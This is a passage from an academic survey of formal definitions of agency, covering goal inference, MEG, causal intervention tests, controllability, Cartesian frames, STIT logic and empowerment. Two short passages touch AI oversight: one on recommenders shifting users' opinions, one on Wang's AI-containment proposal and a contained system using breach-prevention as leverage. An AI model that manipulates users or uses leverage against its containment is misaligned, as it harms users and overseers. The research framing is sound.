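A difference of d between the two columns means odds of e^d to 1. For the trip to the magenta balloon, the difference is 6.85, so the odds are more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow trip to the blue balloon also counts as agency, because the balloon was hard to reach and a device would have been unlikely to get there at all.

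Random movement exposes a weakness in the calculation, which gives a probability of 0.92 that the system is a device even though neither description explains the movement well. This happens because the only alternative to a device is an agent with one of four goals. The triangle that changed goals is a more troubling case. Its result of 30.30 comes from a version of the agent description that allows the goal to change. Without that, the result is 92.14, and the same path would look overwhelmingly like the work of a device. An animal looking for something that isn't on the observer's list of goals could look like a device for the same reason.

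The result also depends on the prior probabilities, and a natural choice is to give shorter computer programs more weight. But a program for a device can contain a general-purpose planner together with a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of that planner to the program. Penalising slow programs weakens this effect, but everything may then look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalised for the time planning takes. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of the goal. They call the resulting probability subjective and accept that it reflects the observer's background knowledge.

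Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections in *Discovering Agents*. If a system makes just one choice between two actions, a direct description of its behaviour is already as short as possible, so describing it by a goal can't be any shorter. The method also considers only what the system actually does. It may therefore class a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because the rock stops water as well as something that wanted to stop it.

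### Measuring how much a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but measures how goal-directed a system is instead of asking whether it is an agent or a device. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function.

To make the prediction, they need to know how something with that utility function would behave. They don't want to count only perfect performers, so they consider every level of success that is possible, from the worst expected utility to the best. For each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, which adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of skill. Among these policies they choose the one that best predicts the system, and compare it with guessing at random:

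MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, the maximum is over the policies π* just described, the sum is over the system's decisions D, and n_D is the number of options at decision D.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor and sees cheese on its left or right with equal probability. It goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Let the utility be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that ignores the cheese and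 picks a side at random scores 0.

The measure gives a score of 0 in both trivial cases. Under a reward that is zero everywhere, all policies have the same expected utility, so the best prediction is a random guess. For a rock with only one thing it can do, there is nothing to predict, and log 1 is 0. No system scores above 0 for a utility function that its decisions can't affect, so by this measure the robot in the trap at cell 5 can't be goal-directed towards leaving it, whatever it does.

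The observer need not know the utility function in advance, because the method can search a class of functions for the one that gives the highest score. If those functions may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some function rewards exactly what the system does, as in the example of the rock. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by excluding actions from the variables the functions may depend on, for instance by allowing only utilities over states.

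They tested the measure in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent had to travel from one corner to another past a cliff while wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell. With one move in ten random, it scored 2.4 for the environment's own reward and 26.1 for the best utility function that the search found. With nine in ten random, both scores were below 0.1. In another test the agent always played optimally, but the target grew from one square to four. Its score for the environment's reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. Reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it, since more policies would do so by luck. The score for the best utility function stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent kept heading for the nearest part of the target and so behaved as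 if that part were its whole goal.

MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if the robot's decisions affect where it is next week only through where it is tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's position is at least as high as its score for next week's. Any preference about next week implies a preference about tomorrow, because each of tomorrow's positions is worth the average value of the positions it leads to. An observer can therefore find evidence of a distant goal without waiting until next week. The same result makes it hard to tell whether the robot values tomorrow's position for itself or only as a means to next week's.

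A system that reliably chooses the worst action under a utility function scores as high as one that reliably chooses the best. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither result is likely to be an accident, though they note that the score could be made negative for systems that do worse than chance. A mouse that always runs away from cheese may dislike cheese, or it may want cheese and be reliably wrong about how to get it. These explanations are about equally simple, so it is difficult to choose between them on that basis. The title of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) states the general claim.

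The measure also gives high scores to some systems that succeed only by luck. Suppose the cheese is always on the right, and a wind-up toy that always rolls right takes the mouse's place. The toy gets the cheese every time and scores 0.69, the same as a perfect mouse. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations in which someone has observed the system, so a goal that fits there may be spurious. They suggest that changing the system's circumstances and checking whether the goal still predicts what it does may solve this problem.

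### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues propose defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. For example, a firm that sets its price to make a profit would set a different one if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

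The main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, and ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, against 0.3 if it chooses left, so it chooses right. If the cheese is instead on the right only 10% of the time, the chances are reversed, and a mouse that has learned of the change chooses left. It also chooses left if the cheese keeps its original probabilities but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it did not choose.

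The test depends on a distinction between variables and the mechanisms that determine them. The mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese are ordinary variables. Behind each there is a mechanism: the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the placing of the cheese. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the decision rule changes. Two further checks show what the rule is responding to:

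1. Cut the mouse's choice off from its effects, so that it ends up in the same place whatever it does. If the rule no longer responds to where the cheese is, then it was responding because of what the choice could achieve.
2. Cut a variable off from everything that depends on it. If the rule still responds to that variable's mechanism, the mouse values the variable for itself. If not, the variable was only a means.

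The mouse's position is a means to getting the cheese, because the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. Getting the cheese passes both checks, so the procedure labels it a utility and the mouse's choice a decision. Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure finds the correct decisions and utilities under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes.

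### The rewired thermostat

A thermostat looks much like the mouse until someone changes what its actions do. Suppose it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17. It switches the heater on, the room warms up, and at 20 degrees it switches the heater off. Now suppose an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room. At 17 degrees the thermostat still switches it on, and leaves it on as the room gets colder. A system with the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees would have reversed its rule, but the thermostat's rule hasn't changed, so it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

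MEG gives a different result. If the utility function depends on whether the room gets closer to 20 degrees, a thermostat that always switches correctly scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. After the rewiring, it always makes the worst choice for the temperature, so it still scores 0.69.

If the engineers who designed the thermostat had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat to switch it on above 20 degrees. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, even though the thermostat alone is not. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy generally doesn't adapt once training ends and it is fixed. They admit that considering how a system came about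 can be inconvenient, but argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

A thermostat would pass the test by itself if it checked whether the room got warmer after it switched the heater on, and reversed its rule if the room got colder. Many systems that adapt slowly fall between passing and failing. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a person responds to cold weather by putting on a coat, and a species responds by growing thicker fur over many generations. They suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, which would give the ordinary thermostat a position on a scale instead of a plain "no".

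The definition also requires that the system can find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually adapt when "suitably informed", and it is easy to tell someone that the heater now cools. There is no way to tell an ordinary thermostat, which seems a fair reason to deny that it is an agent. The case is less clear for an animal that could learn about the change in a month, because an experiment that lasts only a day would fail to identify it as an agent.

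The procedure can give the wrong answer even when the experiments go well. Kenton and colleagues describe a robot that helps a person whose preferences it can only infer from her behaviour. The two share a single utility, and the procedure finds one agent instead of two. In another case, one agent can affect its own utility only by changing how a second agent behaves, and the procedure misses the first agent. MacDermott and colleagues add that the definition doesn't specify what makes something a mechanism. They show that the same mouse and cheese can be modelled with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the model that has them. The result also depends on which other variables the model includes.

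### A test of both control and preference

Kenton and colleagues' definition draws on both families of accounts. It requires that a system's actions affect some outcome, which is a condition about control, and that its policy change when the way to reach that outcome changes, which is a condition about preference. A football fan watching a match on television fails the control condition. She cares who wins, but nothing she does affects the score, so in a model of the match her movements are not decisions. The robot that always moves right fails the preference condition. It could reach all five cells from cell 3, but if someone swapped the wires on its motor, it would keep sending the same command and roll to the left.

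Requiring both conditions lets us distinguish what a system is trying to affect from what it merely affects. Kenton and colleagues apply this to content recommendation. Recommenders rewarded for clicks may push people towards extreme opinions, because that makes them easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it gains nothing by changing them. But developers often build such models from records of past clicks. If people had reacted differently to what the system showed them, those records would have been different, and so would the predictions and the policy trained on them. The system's policy therefore responds to how its recommendations change people's opinions, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence on the user.

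However, the condition about control is very weak. It requires only that a system's choices affect an outcome the system responds to, so a mouse that can choose between two squares and a government that can build a railway both meet it. The condition doesn't measure how many outcomes a system can bring about or how reliably it can do so.

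## Agents as systems that can guarantee outcomes

Some accounts of agency start from what a system can force to happen, regardless of what it wants. Most require a guarantee, which means the system has some way of acting that brings about the outcome no matter what else happens. Engineers, game theorists, logicians and AI researchers have all developed versions of this idea.

### Steering a cart and keeping it on its track

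Control engineers ask whether the inputs to a system can steer it from any state to any other. Around 1960, Rudolf Kalman worked out a test for systems whose state changes according to

x′ = Ax + Bu

Here x is a list of n numbers describing the state, x′ is its rate of change and u is the input. The matrix A determines how the state changes without input, and the matrix B determines how the input changes the state. The system has *Kalman controllability* if, for every starting state and every target state, some input takes the system from the first to the second in finite time.

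The test is whether the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, meaning that n of its columns are independent. B is the direction in which the input moves the state directly, AB is the direction in which that change then moves the state, and so on. With a single input the matrix is square, so it has rank n exactly when it is invertible (lecture slide, *Controllability Matrix*).

A cart on a straight track has two state variables, its position p and its velocity v. The input u is a push that changes the velocity, so p′ = v and v′ = u. A therefore has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), B is the column (0, 1), and AB is the column (1, 0). B and AB are independent, so the matrix [B AB] has rank 2 and the cart is Kalman controllable. To move the cart one metre from rest and stop it there, an operator can accelerate it at one metre per second squared for one second and then brake equally hard for another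 second.

Now suppose the cart rolls along a conveyor belt at a constant speed v relative to the belt, and the operator controls only the belt's speed, u. Then p′ = v + u and v′ = 0, so B is (1, 0), AB is (0, 0), and the rank is 1. The operator can bring the cart to any position but can never change v.

A system may be able to reach a state but not stay there. The cart on the track can pass the three-metre mark at two metres per second, but it can't remain in that state because its position is changing. The test also allows pushes of any strength and doesn't account for outside disturbances such as wind.

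The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory, which studies whether a system can stay within a set K of acceptable states. The *viability kernel* of K contains every state in K from which some way of acting keeps the system in K forever. It is the largest part of K that the system can stay within. Suppose the track is ten metres long and the motor can change the cart's velocity by at most one metre per second each second. A cart moving at speed v then needs v²/2 metres to stop. At the eight-metre mark, a cart moving right at two metres per second can stop exactly at the end of the track, so its state is in the kernel. At three metres per second it would need 4.5 metres, so its state is outside the kernel even though the cart is still on the track.

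If wind can cancel up to half of the motor's braking, the worst-case stopping distance doubles to v². The cart moving at two metres per second could need four metres to stop but has only two. It might still stop in time if the wind drops, but it can't guarantee that.

### Choices, environments and worlds

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) presents a much more general model. A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set A of choices open to the agent, a set E of environments, and a function that assigns a possible world a · e in a set W to each pair of a choice a and an environment e. A finite frame can be written as a table with a row for each choice, a column for each environment and a world in each cell.

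*Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the post that first presented the theory, describes the choices as ways the agent can choose to be, which need not be movements. The theory doesn't require deciding whether a speaker's output is her words or the movement of her mouth, because it concerns only which facts she can make true. It represents a fact as the set of worlds in which that fact holds. For example, the fact that woolly mammoths exist is the set of all worlds with woolly mammoths.

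Four definitions describe how an agent relates to a set of worlds S:

- S is *ensurable* if some row lies entirely inside S. In symbols, there is an a in A such that a · e is in S for every e in E.
- S is *preventable* if some row lies entirely outside S.
- S is *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.
- S is *observable* if, for every two choices a₀ and a₁, the agent also has a choice that leads to the same world as a₀ whenever the result is in S, and to the same world as a₁ whenever it is not.

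In this sense, observing a fact means being able to act on it. For example, an agent observes rain if, for any two of its options, it can also choose to take one when it rains and the other when it doesn't.

### The umbrella, the forecast and the meteor

Garrabrant's main example has three versions, which all fit in one table:

| Choice | Rain | Sun | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Umbrella in rain | Umbrella in sun | Meteor |
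| No umbrella | No umbrella in rain | No umbrella in sun | Meteor |
| Umbrella only if it rains | Umbrella in rain | No umbrella in sun | Meteor |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | No umbrella in rain | Umbrella in sun | Meteor |

In the version without a forecast, the agent has only the first two choices, and the weather is either rain or sun. The agent controls only whether it has an umbrella. It can't observe the weather, because none of its choices depend on the weather.

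Even this small frame shows why being able to ensure something differs from controlling it. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, names the four possible combinations, and the umbrella example includes all of them if the agent gets wet only when it is in the rain without an umbrella:

| Fact | Can ensure it | Can prevent it | Wang's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has an umbrella | Yes | Yes | Full control |
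| The agent stays dry | Yes | No | Positive determination |
| The agent gets wet | No | Yes | Adverse determination |
| It rains | No | No | Full inability |

The agent can't prevent itself from staying dry because even if it leaves the umbrella at home, the sun may shine.

With a forecast, the agent has all four choices. The agent can now observe whether it rains, and it controls a second fact, whether its umbrella matches the weather. It can ensure a match by taking the umbrella only if it rains, and prevent one by taking it only if it is sunny. The agent can't make any new movements, so the extra control comes entirely from information.

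The last version adds an environment in which a meteor strikes before the agent exists. The agent now controls nothing, because every row includes the meteor world. The agent can't ensure any set of worlds that leaves it out, and can't prevent any set that includes it. The same argument applies to any frame with an environment in which every choice leads to the same world.

The agent can still ensure that it has an umbrella if no meteor strikes, since the set of worlds where this holds includes the meteor world. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* suggests that someone who dislikes the result could count everything the agent can ensure or prevent as its output. The post also mentions an operation called *assume*, which *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines as deleting some of the columns. Once we assume that there is no meteor, the agent regains everything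 it controlled in the forecast version. But the modeller makes this assumption, and nothing in the frame determines which environments a modeller may delete.

The agent can also observe whether the meteor strikes, even though the agent doesn't exist when it does. The agent's choices make no difference in the meteor column, so it trivially meets the condition for observing the meteor.

### Why nothing is both controllable and observable

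In a frame with at least one environment, no set can be both controllable and observable. The proof first shows that if S is observable, each column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it:

1. Suppose that in some environment e, the choice a₀ leads to a world in S and a₁ leads to a world outside S.
2. Because S is observable, the agent has a choice a that copies a₁ whenever its result is in S and copies a₀ whenever its result is outside S.
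3. If a · e is in S, it must equal a₁ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, it must equal a₀ · e, which is in S. Both are contradictions.

If S were also controllable, one row would lie entirely inside S and another entirely outside it. Any column would then contain a world in S and a world outside S, which we have just ruled out.

In ordinary terms, no agent can carry out the plan "take an umbrella if and only if I don't take one". An agent with only one choice observes everything and controls nothing, so a rock lying in a field counts as observing the weather perfectly. An agent facing only one environment decides everything that its choices can affect but observes only trivial facts. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* admits that such results may be counterintuitive, but argues that in a theory about choices, the closest thing to an input is whatever the agent can make its choices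 depend on.

A thermostat can both sense and change a room's temperature without violating the theorem, because the temperature at noon and the temperature at one o'clock are different facts. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* treats this as a hint about how to derive time from the frame, since the facts an agent can observe must in some sense come before those it controls.

### Guarantees against other players

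Game theorists had studied guarantees long before Garrabrant. They use a *game form*, which lists each player's possible actions and the outcome of every combination. As *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) points out, a game form doesn't need to include the players' preferences. An *effectivity function* lists, for each group of players, the sets of outcomes the group can force. If we treat the group as the agent and everyone else as the environment, these are the agent's ensurable sets.

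There are two conditions that might count as being able to force a set S:

- One choice works against every environment: there is an a such that, for every e, a · e is in S.
- For every environment some choice works: for every e, there is an a such that a · e is in S.

The order of "there is" and "for every" matters, as the game of Matching Pennies shows. Two players each show heads or tails at the same time. For every side one player shows, there is a side the other could show to match it, but neither player can choose a side that is sure to match.

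Suppose Ann and an opponent each choose a side of a coin to show, and neither chooses at random. Ann wins $1 if the coins match and loses $1 if they don't. The best result she can guarantee is a loss of $1. If her opponent had to choose first and show her his coin, he couldn't stop her from winning $1. *A substitute for the classical Neumann–Morgenstern characteristic function in cooperative differential games* (2019) describes general versions of these two values and notes that the guaranteed value is never higher than the other.

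A player who moves second can base her choice on the other player's coin. She has four strategies: always show heads, always show tails, copy the other coin, or show its opposite. Copying guarantees a match. The four strategies correspond to the four choices of the agent with a forecast, which can likewise guarantee that its umbrella matches the weather. Without this advance information, the agent has only the weaker kind of ability, because each kind of weather has a matching choice but no single choice matches both.

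In a two-player game, the weaker condition holds for Ann if, for each choice Ben could make, she has a choice that achieves S. Ben then can't guarantee that S fails. *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017) discusses *determined* game forms, in which, for every set of outcomes, either one player can guarantee an outcome in the set or the other can guarantee one outside it. The two conditions are equivalent in these games. They differ in Matching Pennies because neither player alone can determine whether the coins match.

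Marc Pauly's *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002) attaches a game form to every state of a system, with further states as the outcomes. Wang lists the five conditions that an effectivity function has to satisfy to describe such a game:

1. No group can force the impossible.
2. Every group can force the set of all outcomes.
3. A group that can force a set can also force any larger set that contains it.
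4. If one group can force X and a group with no members in common with it can force Y, together they can force both X and Y.
5. All the players together can force an outcome outside X unless X is inevitable.

When there are finitely many outcomes, every function that satisfies these conditions describes some game form. The conditions don't guarantee this when there are infinitely many outcomes, and *Completeness of Epistemic Coalition Logic with Group Knowledge* (2011) includes a sixth condition.

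These conditions make full control exclusive. If Ann could force S and everyone else could force its complement, then together they could force both, which is impossible. So if Ann can both ensure and prevent S, nobody else can do either. This can conflict with everyday ideas of shared control. A learner driving alone controls whether the car stops. If an instructor with a second brake pedal joins her, each can ensure that the car stops but neither can prevent it, so only the two of them together have full control.

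Wang applies the four categories to AI containment and proposes that a contained system should have full inability over critical facts, such as whether a breach occurs, because a system that could guarantee no breach might use that ability as leverage. This seems too strict. If a system can avoid a breach by doing nothing, it can prevent one, so meeting Wang's condition would require leaving some other way for a breach to happen.

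### Seeing to it that something happens

An effectivity function describes what agents can force, but not what they do. Philosophers describe what agents do with a logic called STIT, from "sees to it that". It represents time as a tree of moments. A *history* is one complete path through the tree, and several histories may pass through the same moment. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007) give the following definitions in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*.

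At each moment, an agent's choices divide the histories that pass through that moment into separate groups. Choosing narrows the future to one of these groups, which may contain more than one history. The choices of different agents must be independent, so every combination of them leaves at least one history possible.

In the *Chellas* version of the operator, named after the logician Brian Chellas, an agent sees to it that φ if φ is true in every history compatible with the agent's current choice. The condition also holds for facts that no one could affect. If today is Tuesday in every history through this moment, everyone sees to it that today is Tuesday. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) uses this example to explain the term "settled true".

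The *deliberative* version excludes such cases by adding that φ is false in at least one history through the moment:

agent i deliberatively sees to it that φ if and only if [i]φ and not □φ

Here [i]φ means that i's current choice guarantees φ, and □φ means that φ is settled.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take her umbrella and doesn't know if it will rain. If she takes it, she stays dry in every history compatible with that choice. She could have got wet without it, so she sees to it that she stays dry. If she leaves it at home and the sun shines, she also stays dry, but she doesn't see to it. Pauly's logic describes her the same way in both cases, as able to ensure that she stays dry. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (Khaitovich, 2022) identifies STIT's main advantage as its ability to also express what choices agents make and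 what they in fact achieve.

The deliberative operator requires less of the alternatives than full control does. The woman can't guarantee that she gets wet, so she doesn't control whether she stays dry. She can still see to it that she stays dry, because her other choice might have left her wet. The deliberative operator seems closer than full control to how people assign credit for an outcome. We would say that a lifeguard saved a swimmer even if the swimmer might have survived without her.

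The tree of moments also changes the meteor case. If the meteor would have struck before the woman was alive, no history in which it strikes passes through the moment at her front door, so it has no effect on what she sees to. The definition therefore excludes past dangers without an assumption from the modeller, but it doesn't exclude future ones, such as a gust that might snatch the umbrella away.

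Independence preserves each person's status as an agent, but it also excludes much of what people mean by making someone do something. If a robber threatens a cashier who can still refuse, the robber's choice doesn't guarantee that the till opens. The robber therefore doesn't see to it that the cashier opens the till, even if the cashier does so.

### Agents without preferences and agents made of agents

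An account based on guarantees needs no utility function. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* says that utilities could later be added to the theory, which for now describes only what agents could do. The account doesn't require inferring goals from behaviour, since two systems with the same table can ensure the same things even if their goals are opposite. It also applies to an agent that can't rank some outcomes against others. However, a frame alone can't be used to predict which row the agent will choose.

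The theory also lets us describe the same situation in less detail by grouping worlds into coarser ones. If we group the umbrella worlds into "wet" and "dry", the agent without a forecast can still ensure "dry", but it no longer controls anything. Before, it controlled whether it had an umbrella, which the coarser description leaves out. Whether an agent has any control may therefore depend on how finely we describe the world. An advantage of the theory is that it makes this dependence explicit and gives rules for moving between levels.

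Groups can be agents too. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a corporation, which they can treat as one agent, as several departments or as individual employees. They call each smaller agent a *subagent* of the larger one. To an employee, the rest of the company is part of the environment. A person can also be a subagent of her earlier self. A driver who has promised not to take the country road is one, because she faces the same environment with fewer choices than before.

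STIT handles groups similarly. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) defines two agents' joint choice as the set of worlds that both of their individual choices leave possible. If Ann and Ben both show heads in Matching Pennies, each choice leaves two outcomes open, but only one outcome is compatible with both. Together they see to it that the coins match, although neither does so alone. These accounts require only information about what a group's members can do, not a weighted sum of their utilities like Harsanyi's.

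An agent that can choose which of two frames to act in may control something it could not control in either frame alone. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) originally claimed otherwise, but Garrabrant withdrew the claim after Ramana Kumar found a counterexample. Kumar's frames work like two unreliable switches for the same lamp. One has a position that is sure to turn the lamp on but none that is sure to turn it off, and the other has the opposite fault. Someone with only one of the switches does not control the lamp, but someone who can choose between them can guarantee either outcome.

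### One chance of failure

An agent can't guarantee an outcome if there is any chance of failure. The robot whose wheels slip one time in ten has a 0.81 chance of getting from cell 3 to cell 5 in two moves, but it can't ensure that it gets there. With ten moves it will fail only about nine times in a billion, but cell 5 still isn't ensurable, just as it wouldn't be for a robot whose wheels slip almost every time.

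The slipping wheels have the same effect as the meteor. In a frame for two moves, one of the environments is that the wheels slip both times, which leaves the robot in cell 3 whatever it chose. Because of this one environment, the robot has no control over where it ends up, even though it usually goes exactly where it tries to go.

One reply is that these theories use "ability" in a deliberately strong sense. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* compares the ability to guarantee an outcome to having a winning strategy. That is the right standard for some purposes. An engineer keeping a cart on its track wants to know what will work in the worst wind, and a chess player with a winning strategy doesn't need to predict the opponent. But the standard treats the environment as an opponent, even though wind and slippery floors aren't trying to make the agent fail. As a definition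 of agency, it would imply that people control almost nothing, since a stroke or an earthquake could interrupt nearly anything they do.

A defender could instead use Garrabrant's *assume* operation to delete the environment in which the wheels slip twice in a row. This is reasonable if the wheels slip one time in ten, but not if they slip nine times in ten. Distinguishing a robot that nearly always reaches cell 5 from one that hardly ever does requires probabilities, which a Cartesian frame doesn't contain. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding them as future work. *Algebraic Properties of Stochastic Effectivity Functions* (2014) studies probabilistic versions of effectivity functions.

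## Measuring control in bits

A switch that works nine times in ten gives its user a good deal of control over a lamp, though neither position guarantees a result. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication, gives us a way to measure this partial control. We can treat the switch as a channel that carries a message from the user to the lamp, and calculate how much of the message gets through.

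### From uncertainty to capacity

The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity X measures, in bits, how uncertain it is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice among eight equally likely options has 3 bits, since it takes three yes-or-no questions to identify the option. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because the result is usually predictable.

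*Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y | X) is the average entropy that Y still has for someone who knows X. Let X be the position of the switch and Y the state of the lamp, and suppose that either position gives the wrong result one time in ten. If the user chooses each position half the time, the lamp is on half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. H(Y | X) is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y | X), is 0.53 bits.

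This figure depends on how the user operates the switch. If she chooses "on" nine times in ten, the lamp is on 82% of the time, H(Y) falls to 0.68 and the mutual information to 0.21. If she never changes the position, it is 0. The *channel capacity* removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information that any way of choosing X could achieve:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

Using both positions equally often gives the maximum for this switch, so its capacity is 0.53 bits. Shannon proved that capacity is also the limit on how much information any code can reliably send per use. With a suitable code, someone could set the switch 1,000 times and send about 530 bits, almost without error, to a person watching the lamp.

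| How often the switch gives the wrong result | Possible results | Results the user can guarantee | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One time in ten | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Half the time | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine times in ten | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Always | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Counting possible results gives all five switches the same score, and counting guaranteed results gives a fairly good switch the same score as a useless one. Capacity gives the fairly good switch a higher score than the useless one. It is as high for a switch that is usually wrong as for one that is usually right, because a user who knows about the fault can reverse her choices.

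### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv applied capacity to agents in *Empowerment* in 2005. They wanted an alternative to utility functions, which someone has to design and adjust for each case. A system's *empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from its actions to what it later observes. For n steps starting in state s,

𝔈ₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; O | s)

where O is the observation that follows the last action. The maximum covers every way of choosing the actions, so empowerment measures potential control and doesn't depend on the system's actual policy. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin and colleagues describe it as measuring the options "available and visible to the organism".

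In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of observations that the system can bring about and tell apart, as the survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows. Each sequence of actions leads to exactly one observation, so knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the observation, and the mutual information is just the entropy H(O). This entropy is highest, and equals that logarithm, when all the reachable observations are equally likely.

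Suppose the five-cell robot observes which cell it is in. With two moves it can reach five cells from cell 3, so its empowerment there is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Its empowerment is 2 bits in cells 2 and 4, 1.58 bits in cell 1 and 0 in the trap at cell 5. A robot in cell 3 that chose among the nine two-move sequences at random would achieve 2.20 bits, because three sequences end in cell 3 and one ends in cell 5. It achieves the full 2.32 bits if it chooses sequences so that it ends in each cell a fifth of the time.

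Slippery wheels reduce the robot's empowerment without changing its reachable set. With one move from cell 3, the robot has 1.58 bits of empowerment if its wheels never slip, 1.26 bits if they slip on one in ten attempts to move, and 0.11 bits if they slip on nine in ten.

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv first tried the measure on a maze of 10 by 10 cells. The agent could move in four directions or stay, and with five steps its empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits, or 11 reachable cells, to 5.52 bits, or 46. Cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, although the calculation covered only five steps. If the agent had enough steps to get from any cell to any other, its empowerment would be log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, in every cell, and the measure would no longer separate good positions from bad ones. Salge and colleagues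 call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

### What the system can observe and what it knows

Empowerment includes only effects that the agent can sense. In another experiment, Klyubin and colleagues put a box that the agent could push in the middle of an open grid. When the agent could not sense the box, its empowerment was the same everywhere, as if there were no box. When it could sense the box, its physical effects were the same, but its empowerment was higher near the box because two paths to the same cell could leave the box in different places.

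Requiring an agent to observe the effects of its actions makes sense for an animal that has to learn what its actions do, but it is a stranger requirement for agency in general. A donor who gives anonymously and never hears what became of the money has still acted. A modeller can avoid excluding such cases by measuring the channel from actions to later states rather than to later observations.

Mutual information alone doesn't show control, because it is symmetrical and can come from a common cause. A barometer's reading carries information about tomorrow's rain, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. Salge and colleagues therefore require the probabilities to come from interventions, in which the actions are set from outside and the results observed.

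A system's knowledge also affects its empowerment. Suppose a lamp switch has its wiring reversed on half of all days, at random. Each day, the switch's position fully determines whether the lamp is on, so a user who knows that day's wiring has 1 bit of empowerment. A user who doesn't know the wiring has 0 bits, because each position is as likely to turn the lamp off as on. Salge and colleagues cite a proof that knowing more about the current state never lowers average empowerment. In much the same way, the weather forecast gave the agent control over whether its umbrella matched the weather.

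### Calculating the capacity

With a symmetrical switch it is easy to see that equal use is best. In general someone has to search for the best probabilities, and the usual method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972:

1. Give every action some starting probability, for example the same one. An action that starts at zero stays there.
2. Calculate the overall probability p(o) of each observation.
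3. For each action, calculate d(a) = Σ p(o | a) log₂ [p(o | a) / p(o)], where the sum is over observations. This measures how much the action's results differ from the average.
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2^d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the average of d(a) over the actions barely changes. That average is the capacity.

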